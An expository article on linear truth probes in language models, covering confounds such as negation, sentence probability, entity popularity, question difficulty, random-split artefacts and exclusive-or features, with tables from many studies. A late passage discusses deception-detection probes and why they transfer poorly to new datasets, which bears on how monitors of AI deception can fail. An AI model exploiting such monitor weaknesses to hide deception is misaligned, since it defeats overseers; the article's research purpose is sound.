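*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, tracks the two truth directions through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on affirmative city statements classified other affirmative city statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated city statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, which means they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they generalised well to negated statements.

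Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along each direction.

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | decays | dominates |

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12 in this kind of model, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading because a probe that detected only "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on a set of only negated sentences. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature like association.

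By layer 25, even a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged an AUROC of 0.96 across affirmative, negated and conjoined city statements. Association between cities and countries can't explain that result.

Probing a deep layer isn't always enough, however. Levinstein and Herrmann found reversed rankings in the last nine layers of LLaMA 30B. If every model followed the same course, the general direction should have taken over long before those layers. They read the last word instead of the full stop, but early checks suggested that this made little difference. Poulis and colleagues tested only Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

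### How it changes with the model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure on negations to the language model rather than the probe. In eight Llama models, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

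| Model | Layer read (base, chat or instruct) | Topics that generalised, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12, 13 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13, 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 12, 13 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 33 | 6 |

The four kinds of probe performed almost equally well from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, which supports the view that the choice of probe matters less than the model. Bao and colleagues also argue that the affirmative and general truth directions converge as models become more capable, so special methods for handling polarity should become unnecessary.

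The criterion is lenient, since it counts an AUROC of 0.55 as a success, which would be useless in practice. The choice of layer is a bigger problem. Bao and colleagues read each model only at the layer where true and false statements separate most clearly relative to the spread within each class. In Llama-3.1-8B that is layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Reading a few layers later might well have raised the count above four. Llama-2-7B failed on every topic at layer 12, but it may also have done better at a later layer, because Schouten and Bloem found truth ahead of association at its layer 16, at least for cities.

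Layer choice can't explain all the differences between models, though. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both have 32 layers, but at layer 12 Llama-2-7B generalised on no topics and Llama-3.1-8B on four. More capable models may form the general direction in earlier layers. Testing every layer of all eight models would show whether the weaker ones form it in later layers or not at all.

The training data also matters, even though the result depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is smaller than any model in the table, changing the training data from affirmative statements to an even mix of affirmative and negated ones raised the AUROC on negated facts from 0.079 to 0.954. The model already had a usable truth direction, but the affirmative data didn't single it out. The mix matters less in a capable model, because the truth signal is strong enough to dominate the probe's direction even when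 association predicts the same labels in training.

### Unequal mixtures

Including some negated statements is not enough if they are rare. Let q be the share of affirmative statements in the training set, with half of the statements true in each polarity. The difference of means is then

2g + 2(2q − 1)a

The association term is zero at q = 0.5 and has 80% of its full weight at q = 0.9. Unequal numbers of affirmative and negated statements can therefore affect the difference of means, even though unequal numbers of true and false statements do not.

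The next table assumes that association is 1.5 times as strong as truth and that the noise in every direction has a standard deviation equal to the length of g.

| Affirmative share | AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated | Accuracy on the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.16 | 96% |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.23 | 90% |
| 75% | 0.99 | 0.44 | 83% |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.77 | 83% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% |

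When more than about 72% of the training statements are affirmative, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. A researcher who tested each probe on data like its own training set would still prefer the one trained on 90% affirmative statements, because its accuracy is 90% and the balanced probe's is 84%.

Methods that correct for the covariance of the activations, as logistic regression roughly does, can make better use of a few negated statements. With those statements included, association varies within each class, so these methods give it less weight. When 90% of statements are affirmative, the correction would raise the AUROC on negated statements from 0.23, for the plain difference of means, to 0.50. With half as much noise, it would raise the AUROC from 0.07 to 0.94.

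In their second round of tests, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes that they tested on negated facts with about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones, so only about 3% contained a negation. The probes' accuracy of 53% to 60% is therefore weak evidence that the activations lack a general truth signal. It mostly shows that a small number of negations didn't outweigh a large number of affirmative sentences.

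The combinations of truth and polarity can also be unbalanced when both polarities are equally common. Suppose that 90 of 100 affirmative statements are true, but only 10 of 100 negated ones. The association term vanishes, and the difference of means becomes 2g + 1.6p. Negation therefore pushes the probe's score toward "false", much as topic influenced the score in the example of cities and translations. The probe can still rank statements well within each polarity, but its threshold is too low for affirmative statements and too high for negated ones. Detecting reliance on polarity therefore requires computing accuracy separately for each polarity, whereas separate AUROCs are enough to detect reliance on association.

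Using equal numbers of statements in all four rows of the table of city statements prevents both problems. Computing t_A and t_N separately and adding them also prevents both, without discarding data. The sum is 4g whatever the proportions, although the rarest of the four combinations still limits its precision. Both methods correct only for polarity and association. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, including one trained on both affirmative and negated statements, and each failed at least one of their tests for other confounds.

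Both repairs also require sorting the sentences by polarity, which is easy when a template puts "not" in a fixed place but harder in ordinary prose. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, there is still work to do on reliably telling from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither.

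## Probable text and frequent names

Mixing affirmative and negated sentences also weakens another correlate of truth, the probability of the text. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, and the log probability of a sentence is the sum of the logarithms over its words. "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" and "The city of Baghdad is in China" differ only in the last word, so (ignoring the full stop) their log probabilities differ by

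ln [P(Iraq | The city of Baghdad is in) / P(China | The city of Baghdad is in)]

If a model gives "Iraq" a probability of 0.8 and "China" 0.001 after "Baghdad is in", their log probabilities differ by 6.7 nats. Models learn where Baghdad is by predicting text, and people write that it is in Iraq far more often than that it is in China, so the true sentence also becomes more probable. A probe trained on such statements might only detect whether the last word was probable.

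### Three things called frequency

The probability of a sentence is easy to confuse with the popularity of the things it mentions, meaning how often their names occur in the pretraining data. "Baghdad is in China" contains two very common names but is improbable. Marks and Tegmark used each city in one true and one false statement, so a city's popularity can't predict truth in their data. Popularity becomes a confound when the model writes the answers itself, because it makes more mistakes about obscure subjects.

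A word can also be common among the true statements in the probe's training set, whatever its frequency elsewhere. Suppose that 20% of the cities in a dataset are in China and 0.5% are in Norway, and that someone picks the false countries evenly from a list of 50. Each country then ends 2% of the false statements. If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, about 91% of those ending in "China" are true, but only 20% of those ending in "Norway" are. Drawing false countries in proportion to their frequency among the true statements, as Marks and Tegmark did, prevents this imbalance but doesn't control for sentence probability.

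Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The last column of the table gives the equivalent AUROC for separating true from false statements by log probability alone, assuming log probabilities are normally distributed with equal variance in both classes.

| Statements | Correlation with truth | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|
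| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 0.003 |

The negative correlations arise because the model still assigns high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". On affirmative statements, a truth probe can hardly do better than log probability. For example, probes trained on number comparisons of both kinds classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, but a probe that detected only probability could do the same. Pooling equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements lowers the correlation to about 0.1 for cities and 0.03 for translations, if log probability varies about equally in both groups.

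### A probe for likely endings

To test whether probability could explain their results, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of nonfactual text. LLaMA-13B generated 10,000 pieces of text of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Marks and Tegmark then trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending and tested the probes on true and false statements.

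These probes did poorly on average. They were accurate on some datasets, such as the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on others, especially those where probable statements tend to be false. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text.

The low average is weak evidence for this, since generated text fragments differ from short factual sentences in many ways, any of which may stop a probe from transferring. The scores below chance are more informative, because they mean that the probes carried over something like probability to factual statements and that it gave the wrong answers. By contrast, truth probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities generalised better to negated translations, where more probable statements tend to be false.

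Marks and Tegmark got a stranger result from steering. They added the difference between the mean activations of likely and unlikely texts to the activations of false Spanish translations, and subtracted it from those of true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the effects were 0.70 for false statements and 0.54 for true ones, on the same scale as in their other steering experiments. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they were 0.68 and 0.27. The effect on false statements in the larger model was greater than the 0.58 obtained with the direction from affirmative statements about cities. The logistic regression direction from the same likely and unlikely texts had much smaller effects in the smaller model, 0.05 for false statements and 0.08 for true ones.

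Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability on these translations may explain the result, which they list among their open questions. If the model uses how probable an ending is as evidence of truth, making the ending look more probable would push its answer towards TRUE. The vector's length could also matter, because a vector three times as long as the cities vector, with a cosine of 1/3 to it, would move the activations just as far along the cities direction while pointing mostly elsewhere.

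Steering the model on negated translations could separate these explanations. An expected ending after "does not mean" suggests that the statement is false, so a direction that encodes only probability should push the model towards FALSE, while a direction with a truth component should still push it towards TRUE.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes on models playing historical figures, and acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. They compared falsehoods that a figure would have believed, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether for Darwin, with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. A probe trained to separate the two kinds had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe, which they take as evidence that period plausibility and truth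 are distinct. This evidence is modest, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly.

Another approach is to write plausible falsehoods. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues sampled plausible true and false sentences from data tables and also built datasets from a model's own answers. They only partly reproduced earlier findings on two open models, and generalising to model-generated text remained difficult. Von Klinski and colleagues (2026) went further by writing prompts that make the false answer more likely than the true one.

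### The same statements in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, asked whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording becomes unusual. They changed the statements in five ways:

- inserting, deleting or replacing one to five characters
- adding stray punctuation, from every 25 characters to every 5
- reordering clauses in the manner of Yoda from *Star Wars*
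- translating them into French or Spanish by machine
- negating them and reversing the labels

The statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's true/false collection and three question sets: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. For the question sets, Haller and colleagues joined each question to one of its candidate answers. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

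Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a prompting method called P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of its two possible answers. They trained new probes on each altered dataset, over 2,000 in all, and tested them on held-out statements altered in the same way. Most studies of generalisation train a probe on ordinary statements and test it on unusual ones. Because these probes were trained on altered statements, unfamiliarity with typos alone can't explain a fall in AUROC.

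As a measure of how unfamiliar a text is, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OLMo's training data is public, so perplexity could be checked against how often each six-token sequence occurs in that data. Across the versions of the true/false statements, average perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69.

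On the original true/false statements, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. Scores then fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise the fall by the slope of a line relating AUROC to average perplexity. These are the slopes for the neural network probe in four of the models:

| Model | True/false | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
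| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

The signs of the slopes are easier to interpret than their sizes. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a slope from a single predictor can't go below −1 when both variables are standardised, so the slope of −5.30 must still have some unit. If that unit is perplexity, the 70-billion-parameter model may look brittle partly because it predicts odd text better than smaller models do. Its perplexity then varies over a narrower range, so the same fall in AUROC gives a steeper slope.

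A flat slope can also mean that a probe performed poorly from the start. The linear probe on Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on every dataset, probably because it never separated true from false. Haller and colleagues exclude the smallest Llama model from their comparison of sizes because it started at only 0.59 on the true/false statements. The same caution applies to topics. Virology has a slope of only −0.05 but also starts at 0.59, while high school world history starts at 0.83 and has a slope of −2.04.

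The results could mean that the probes detect familiarity, or that the models retrieve less of their stored information when the wording is odd. Familiar wording alone can't separate true statements from false ones here, because the same alterations apply to both. A probe could still rely on the smaller difference in probability between a true statement and a false one, and a typo in "Baghdad" could shrink that difference. But the typo could equally keep the model from linking the word to the city, which would also weaken any signal of truth.

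Some results favour the explanation that the models themselves do worse. P(True), which doesn't read activations, also deteriorated, with a slope of −0.64 on the true/false statements for Llama 3.1 8B. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered the probe's AUROC more than perplexity would predict, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't be the whole cause. Restricting MMLU to questions that the model answers correctly raised the AUROC but didn't slow its decline. The model may therefore answer a question correctly in the usual wording but fail to represent the truth of the same fact in another wording.

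The probes may also have done worse on the altered statements because random typos and reordered clauses make activations vary more, which adds noise for a probe trained on the same number of examples. Haller and colleagues also chose the layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, though the best layer might have changed. Testing whether the probes depend on probability would require computing the AUROC of log probability within each altered dataset and checking whether it falls along with the probe's. A dataset's average perplexity doesn't show whether its true statements are more probable than its false ones.

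Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the trained probes. This agrees with the earlier results from probes trained on both polarities.

### Popular subjects and correct answers

Many recent probes predict whether a model's own answer is correct, so researchers don't choose the share of true examples. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, provide the most useful test of popularity in this setting. They turned 12,293 Wikidata facts into sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and gave them to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama completed 3,506 correctly.

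They then divided the errors by cause. For each error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, because the model had evidently used information it had learned about the subject. A typical example is saying that Obama was born in Chicago. They called the remaining errors, which are closer to blind guesses, unassociated.

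Popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views, had a large effect on Llama's answers.

| Subject popularity | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of the scale | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest third of the scale | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues next trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The classes were balanced overall, but their balance at each level of popularity depended on the kind of error. When correct answers are pooled with unassociated errors in the full data, the share that is correct rises from 5% for obscure subjects to 60% for popular ones. When they are pooled with associated errors, the share is about 80% for both obscure and popular subjects, so this comparison comes close to controlling for popularity. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with Mistral's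 in brackets.

| Predictor | Against unassociated errors | Against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 (0.92) | 0.69 (0.63) |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 (0.81) | 0.65 (0.57) |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 (0.89) | 0.49 (0.46) |
| Popularity alone | 0.87 (0.84) | 0.48 (0.52) |

A count of page views scores 0.87 without using the model or the answer. The best Llama probe scores 0.93, which is less impressive than it looks because it closes a little under half of the gap between 0.87 and 1. On associated errors, page views are useless and the same kind of probe falls to 0.69.

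Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. But their sorting method makes a large difference likely, because it defines associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers. And if a model believes that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that detects its beliefs should classify that answer as true. With a score of 0.69, the probe is limited as a fact-checker, but it may still detect the model's beliefs correctly.

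The strength of this confound varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares entities at three levels of popularity, measured by the number of Wikidata statements about them. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 51% at the lowest level to 63% at the highest, while Llama 4 Scout's rose only from 51% to 54%. GPT-5.4 gained mainly in recall, which rose from 24% to 39%.

An answer's popularity is distinct from the popularity of the question's subject, and it can correlate with error. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who directed a film and may name a more famous director. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.89 between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option in multiple-choice questions with deliberately popular wrong options. A probe that had learned to associate famous answers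 with correctness would do badly on such questions.

Popularity also does not explain every hard case. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), popularity predicted hard-to-detect errors with an AUROC of only 0.41 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. This seems to conflict with the finding that associated errors are concentrated among popular subjects, but the two studies define hard errors differently.

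### Comparing answers to the same question

Popularity is one source of question difficulty, and other sources have the same effect. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and a model gets 90% of those right and 10% of the hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy then has an AUROC of 0.90, like the topic detector in the invented set of city and translation statements. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much can be predicted from the question alone, and concludes that the model's awareness of its own errors contributes much less than earlier scores suggested.

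Question difficulty is a useful cue for choosing which answers to double-check, but it confounds the claim that a model represents whether a particular answer is incorrect. To test that claim, one can sample several answers to each question and compute the AUROC only over pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. As *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) points out, any detector that gives all answers to a question the same score then gets exactly 0.5.

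Probes usually keep some of their advantage in this test. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), with ten answers per question, the probe's AUROC within questions was well above chance but below its overall AUROC on every dataset. Counting how often the model gave each answer worked about as well as the probe.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles predicted whether its final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Between two answers to the same question, the probe still ranked the correct one higher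 74% of the time, though with only 73 pairs, a rough 95% interval is 64% to 84%. A language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text did about as well as the probe, so the information was also available in the text.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, 2026) tried to remove such cues from the training data. They appended "True" to one copy of each answer and "False" to another, and trained the probe to predict whether the appended word was right. Every question and answer then appears equally often with each label, so neither difficulty nor answer length alone predicts the label. The table compares neural network probes trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using ordinary labels (first) and the new labels (second).

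| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

The probes trained with the new labels transferred better in five of six cases. But they read the appended word, while the ordinary probes read the end of the answer, so Bhandari and colleagues can't attribute the gain to the labels alone.

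Question difficulty also remains a cue under the new labels. A probe could classify "True" as correct after answers to easy questions and "False" as correct after answers to hard ones, and in the example with 90% and 10% it would be right 90% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their neural network probes may combine cues in this way. A linear probe would need an exclusive-or feature to combine them, as in CCS. The best linear probes in Bhandari and colleagues' study generally transferred less well than the neural network, but they beat it on PopQA with Qwen.

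Testing only on questions with both a correct and an incorrect answer removes difficulty as a confound, but it also discards most of the questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. If each answer to a question has a 95% chance of being correct, ten samples include both correct and incorrect answers only 40% of the time. At 99%, they do so only 10% of the time.

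## Balanced datasets with misleading random splits and constant features

A dataset balanced on every feature its author considered can still give misleading probe scores. Splitting it randomly into training and test data can undo the balance, and a feature that never varies in the training data can change which direction a probe finds.

### How a surplus becomes a deficit

Suppose ten statements in a dataset mention India, five true and five false, so the word "India" carries no information about truth. A random split puts eight in the training set and two in the test set. If five true and three false statements go into training, both test statements are false, and a probe that has learned "India means true" gets both wrong.

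When two of the ten statements are drawn at random for testing, they have the same label four times out of nine, and most of the remaining training statements then have the opposite label. A probe that follows the training majority for India, and guesses when there is a tie, will average 28% accuracy on the test statements.

In general, let a group have n true and n false statements, with T true and F false ones in training. The test set gets the rest, so its surplus of true statements is

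(n − T) − (n − F) = −(T − F)

When a balanced group is split, any surplus of one label in the training set leaves an equal deficit of that label in the test set. The deficit is proportionally larger because the test set is smaller. With an 80/20 split, a balanced group that is 55% true in training is 30% true in testing.

Matched pairs, like the true and false statements about each city in Marks and Tegmark's data, make random splits more misleading. When Marks and Tegmark tested a probe on the dataset it was trained on, they held out a random 20% of the statements. About four fifths of the held-out statements then have their opposite in the training set. A probe that had only memorised which cities were "true" would mislabel those statements and guess on the rest, so it would get about 10% right. Their transfer results don't have this problem, because they tested those probes on other datasets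 in full.

The extreme case is leave-one-out testing, which people use when examples are scarce. They train on all examples but one, test on that one, and repeat for every example. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, point out that removing a label y from N labels with mean μ leaves a training mean of (μN − y)/(N − 1), which is always lower when the held-out example is positive than when it is negative. A predictor that ignores the data and outputs minus the training mean therefore reaches an AUROC of 1. Ordinary classifiers' scores tend to follow the training mean, which pushes their AUROC below chance. Logistic regression on random features and random labels averaged 0.23, instead of the 0.5 a fair test would give.

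### Scores below chance in a shuffled network

Marks ran into the artefact in 2024 while probing a copy of LLaMA-2-13B after shuffling the numbers within each of its weight matrices. Shuffling erases what the model learned but keeps many of the weights' statistical properties. The shuffled model has no information about where cities are, so a truth probe should score about 50% on held-out statements about them. The probe scored well below that, and readers asked how this was possible.

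The data were 1,500 city statements and their 1,500 negations, with a random 80% used for training. Each activation has 5,120 numbers, more than enough for a linear probe to fit any labels on 2,400 statements. Without a truth signal in the activations, the probe could only fit chance differences in how often particular words appeared in true and false training statements. Each city has two true and two false statements, so predicting the majority label of a city's training statements would give an accuracy of about 16% on the held-out statements.

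Marks repeated the experiments on 10,000 generated texts to check that scores far below 50% don't occur with more data. Each text ended with a likely or unlikely token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". But the larger set also lacked the matched statements, so the check can't show that size made the difference. A linear probe can typically fit random labels on up to twice as many examples as it has dimensions, so memorising would still be possible with 8,000 training texts.

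### Ways to split fairly

One remedy is to split by entity, so that all statements about a city go to the same side. Each city then has equal numbers of true and false statements on its side of the split. Countries may still be unbalanced, because a true statement ending in "China" and a false one come from different cities. If the dataset includes negations, keeping all four statements about a city together balances the countries too, since "is in China" and "is not in China" have opposite labels. With only affirmative statements, the split would also have to group by country, and the false countries would link nearly all the cities into one group. Splitting by entity also leaves fewer independent units, which makes the test score noisier.

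A reader suggested drawing the training and test sets independently from the full data, with replacement, taking perhaps 500 training statements and 100 test statements from each of the two city datasets. A surplus of true or false statements in one set would then be unrelated to the balance of the other. However, about 28% of the test statements would also be in the training set, so a probe that only memorised exact statements and guessed on the rest would score about 64%.

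Larger datasets help if they contain more statements per group. With ten statements about India, the share of true statements in the test set typically differs from 50% by 33 percentage points. With 1,000 statements, the difference is about 3 points. Adding more cities with two statements each leaves every pair as unbalanced as before, though a probe can memorise only a limited number of pairs.

Austin and colleagues instead restore the balance after each split. For every held-out example, they drop a random training example of the opposite class, so the training mean never changes. This removes one more training example per fit, but it raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81 on 49 standard datasets. Stratifying the test sets also works, but only when the class counts divide evenly among them. In their simulations, stratified test sets of five examples removed the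 bias when 20% of the data were positive, but not when 10% were.

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe the same problem in brain imaging, with a confound in place of the class label. Their invented experiment has four runs, each with conditions A and B, two in the order AB and two in the order BA. The measurement depends only on the order. It is 10 for the first condition in a run and 20 for the second. Both conditions average 15, so an ordinary t-test correctly finds no difference. But a classifier trained on three runs and tested on the remaining one gets every case wrong. If the test run is AB, two of the three training runs are BA, so the classifier learns to associate A with the higher number, but A has the lower number in the test run.

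Choosing the order at random in each run gives 50% on average over experiments, but any single experiment scores 0%, 75% or 100%. Putting one AB run and one BA run in each test set gives exactly 50% every time. To find such faults, Görgen and colleagues recommend running the whole analysis on the confound alone before collecting data. For a truth probe, this means replacing each activation with a code for the city or country, keeping the same split and fitting method, and checking that the score is close to 50%.

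### Features that never vary in training

Even a fair split doesn't help with features that are constant throughout the dataset. Let a be whether a statement is true and b an unrelated property, such as whether the speaker is Bob. Their exclusive-or holds when a and b differ. If Bob never speaks in the training data, the exclusive-or is identical to truth there, but it becomes the opposite of truth on data where Bob is always the speaker.

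A probe can use this only if the model has a direction for the exclusive-or. Suppose it does, and that a, b and the exclusive-or have perpendicular directions of equal strength. In the training data, true and false statements differ equally along the truth direction and the exclusive-or direction, so the probe direction is the sum of the two. The last column shows the resulting scores.

| Statement | Truth | b | Exclusive-or | Score |
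|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, b absent | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| False, b absent | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, b present | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, b present | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly but performs at chance when b changes. Any training set holds many features constant, so if models represented every exclusive-or this strongly, probes would rarely transfer to new data.

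Probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, which fits this pattern because association (whether a city and a country belong together) is the exclusive-or of truth and polarity, with its sign reversed. But association is a useful thing for a model to represent, and the reason to combine two arbitrary features is less obvious.

### The Alice and Bob experiment

Marks doubted that models do this and ran an experiment expecting to refute it. Marks added the prefix "Alice:" to half of the city statements, along with their negations, and "Bob:" to the rest. Marks then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, including one for the exclusive-or of "the speaker is Alice" and "the sentence contains 'not'". This combination has no evident use for predicting text.

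A probe that detects only the two separate features can reach 75% accuracy on their exclusive-or by predicting "yes" whenever at least one is present. Marks's probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy on every exclusive-or tested, including those with other added words and other kinds of text. The split artefact can't explain this, since it lowers held-out scores. When Marks centred affirmative and negated statements separately, so that no linear probe could detect "not", probes could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" and the speaker.

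In the shuffled network, probes could still detect the speaker and the word "not", but the probe for their exclusive-or didn't exceed 75% accuracy. The combination therefore seems to depend on what the model learned rather than on passing text through many random layers. A reader who tried something similar with Amazon reviews and a different model also got no more than 75%, so the effect may not be universal.

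Nevertheless, a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, where the geometry implied it would score 50%. A probe trained on affirmative statements did transfer poorly to negated ones.

### Why probes often transfer anyway

The most common reply is that exclusive-or features exist but are less salient than basic ones. In Marks's data, "not" appeared along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, but their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth.

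The arithmetic for a difference-of-means probe is the same as for association and negated statements. If the exclusive-or is r times as strong as truth, the gap between true and false statements is proportional to 1 + r² when b has its training value and to 1 − r² when b is reversed. The next table assumes noise with a standard deviation equal to the strength of the truth signal.

| Strength of exclusive-or relative to truth | AUROC, b as in training | AUROC, b reversed |
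|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

An exclusive-or at a quarter of truth's strength barely lowers the probe's score. At half strength it lowers the score by 0.11 here, but with half as much noise the probe would still reach 0.97. But if sixteen constant features each have an exclusive-or at a quarter of truth's strength, and all of them reverse at once, they cancel the truth signal completely. This accumulation would fit the common experience that probes get gradually worse as the new data become less like the old, although many other things could also cause that.

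Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, suggests why a probe might learn a basic feature rather than the exclusive-or of two features. Newgas trained a small network to compute "both are on" for every pair among 100 inputs, only three of which were on at a time. A linear readout of its neurons could also recover the exclusive-or of a pair, which the network was not trained to compute. But this readout needed much larger weights than one for a single input. In Newgas's example, the squared weights add up to 267 for the exclusive-or and 46 for the single input. A probe trained with a penalty on squared weights will therefore tend to learn the basic feature. Newgas notes that penalizing absolute weights instead can reverse this in some settings.

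Newgas also suggests that such combinations are readable, with some error, whenever a model stores sparse features in sufficiently random directions. This is hard to reconcile with the shuffled LLaMA result. A quick simulation by one of Marks's readers may help explain the discrepancy. In it, random networks made the exclusive-or readable only when the input repeated each feature many times. Shuffling may have destroyed that kind of redundancy, but nobody appears to have tested this.

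Salience doesn't fully predict which directions transfer. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios, and the probes reached AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other datasets. Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations vary most, so missing information didn't cause the lower scores.

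Yoo and Skapars then searched for small subsets of those directions on which a probe trained on role-playing would transfer. With 14 or 15 directions on average, the two weaker scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. The same number of highest-variance directions did far worse on both datasets, so a direction can be prominent in the training data and still be the wrong one to rely on. The search used labels from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible but isn't a usable method. It also doesn't show that exclusive-or features caused the original failures.

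### What balancing can guarantee

A difference-of-means probe has no component along a feature that is equally common among true and false statements. As with polarity, the feature's exclusive-or with truth cancels only if the feature is also present in half the statements.

Balancing features one at a time also leaves their combinations unbalanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give the example of a training set with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word is equally common in both classes, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then misjudge "not very good". Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. In the city data, neither "Baghdad" nor "Iraq" predicts truth alone, but together they determine whether a statement is true. If negated statements are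 added, the combination also has to include the word "not".

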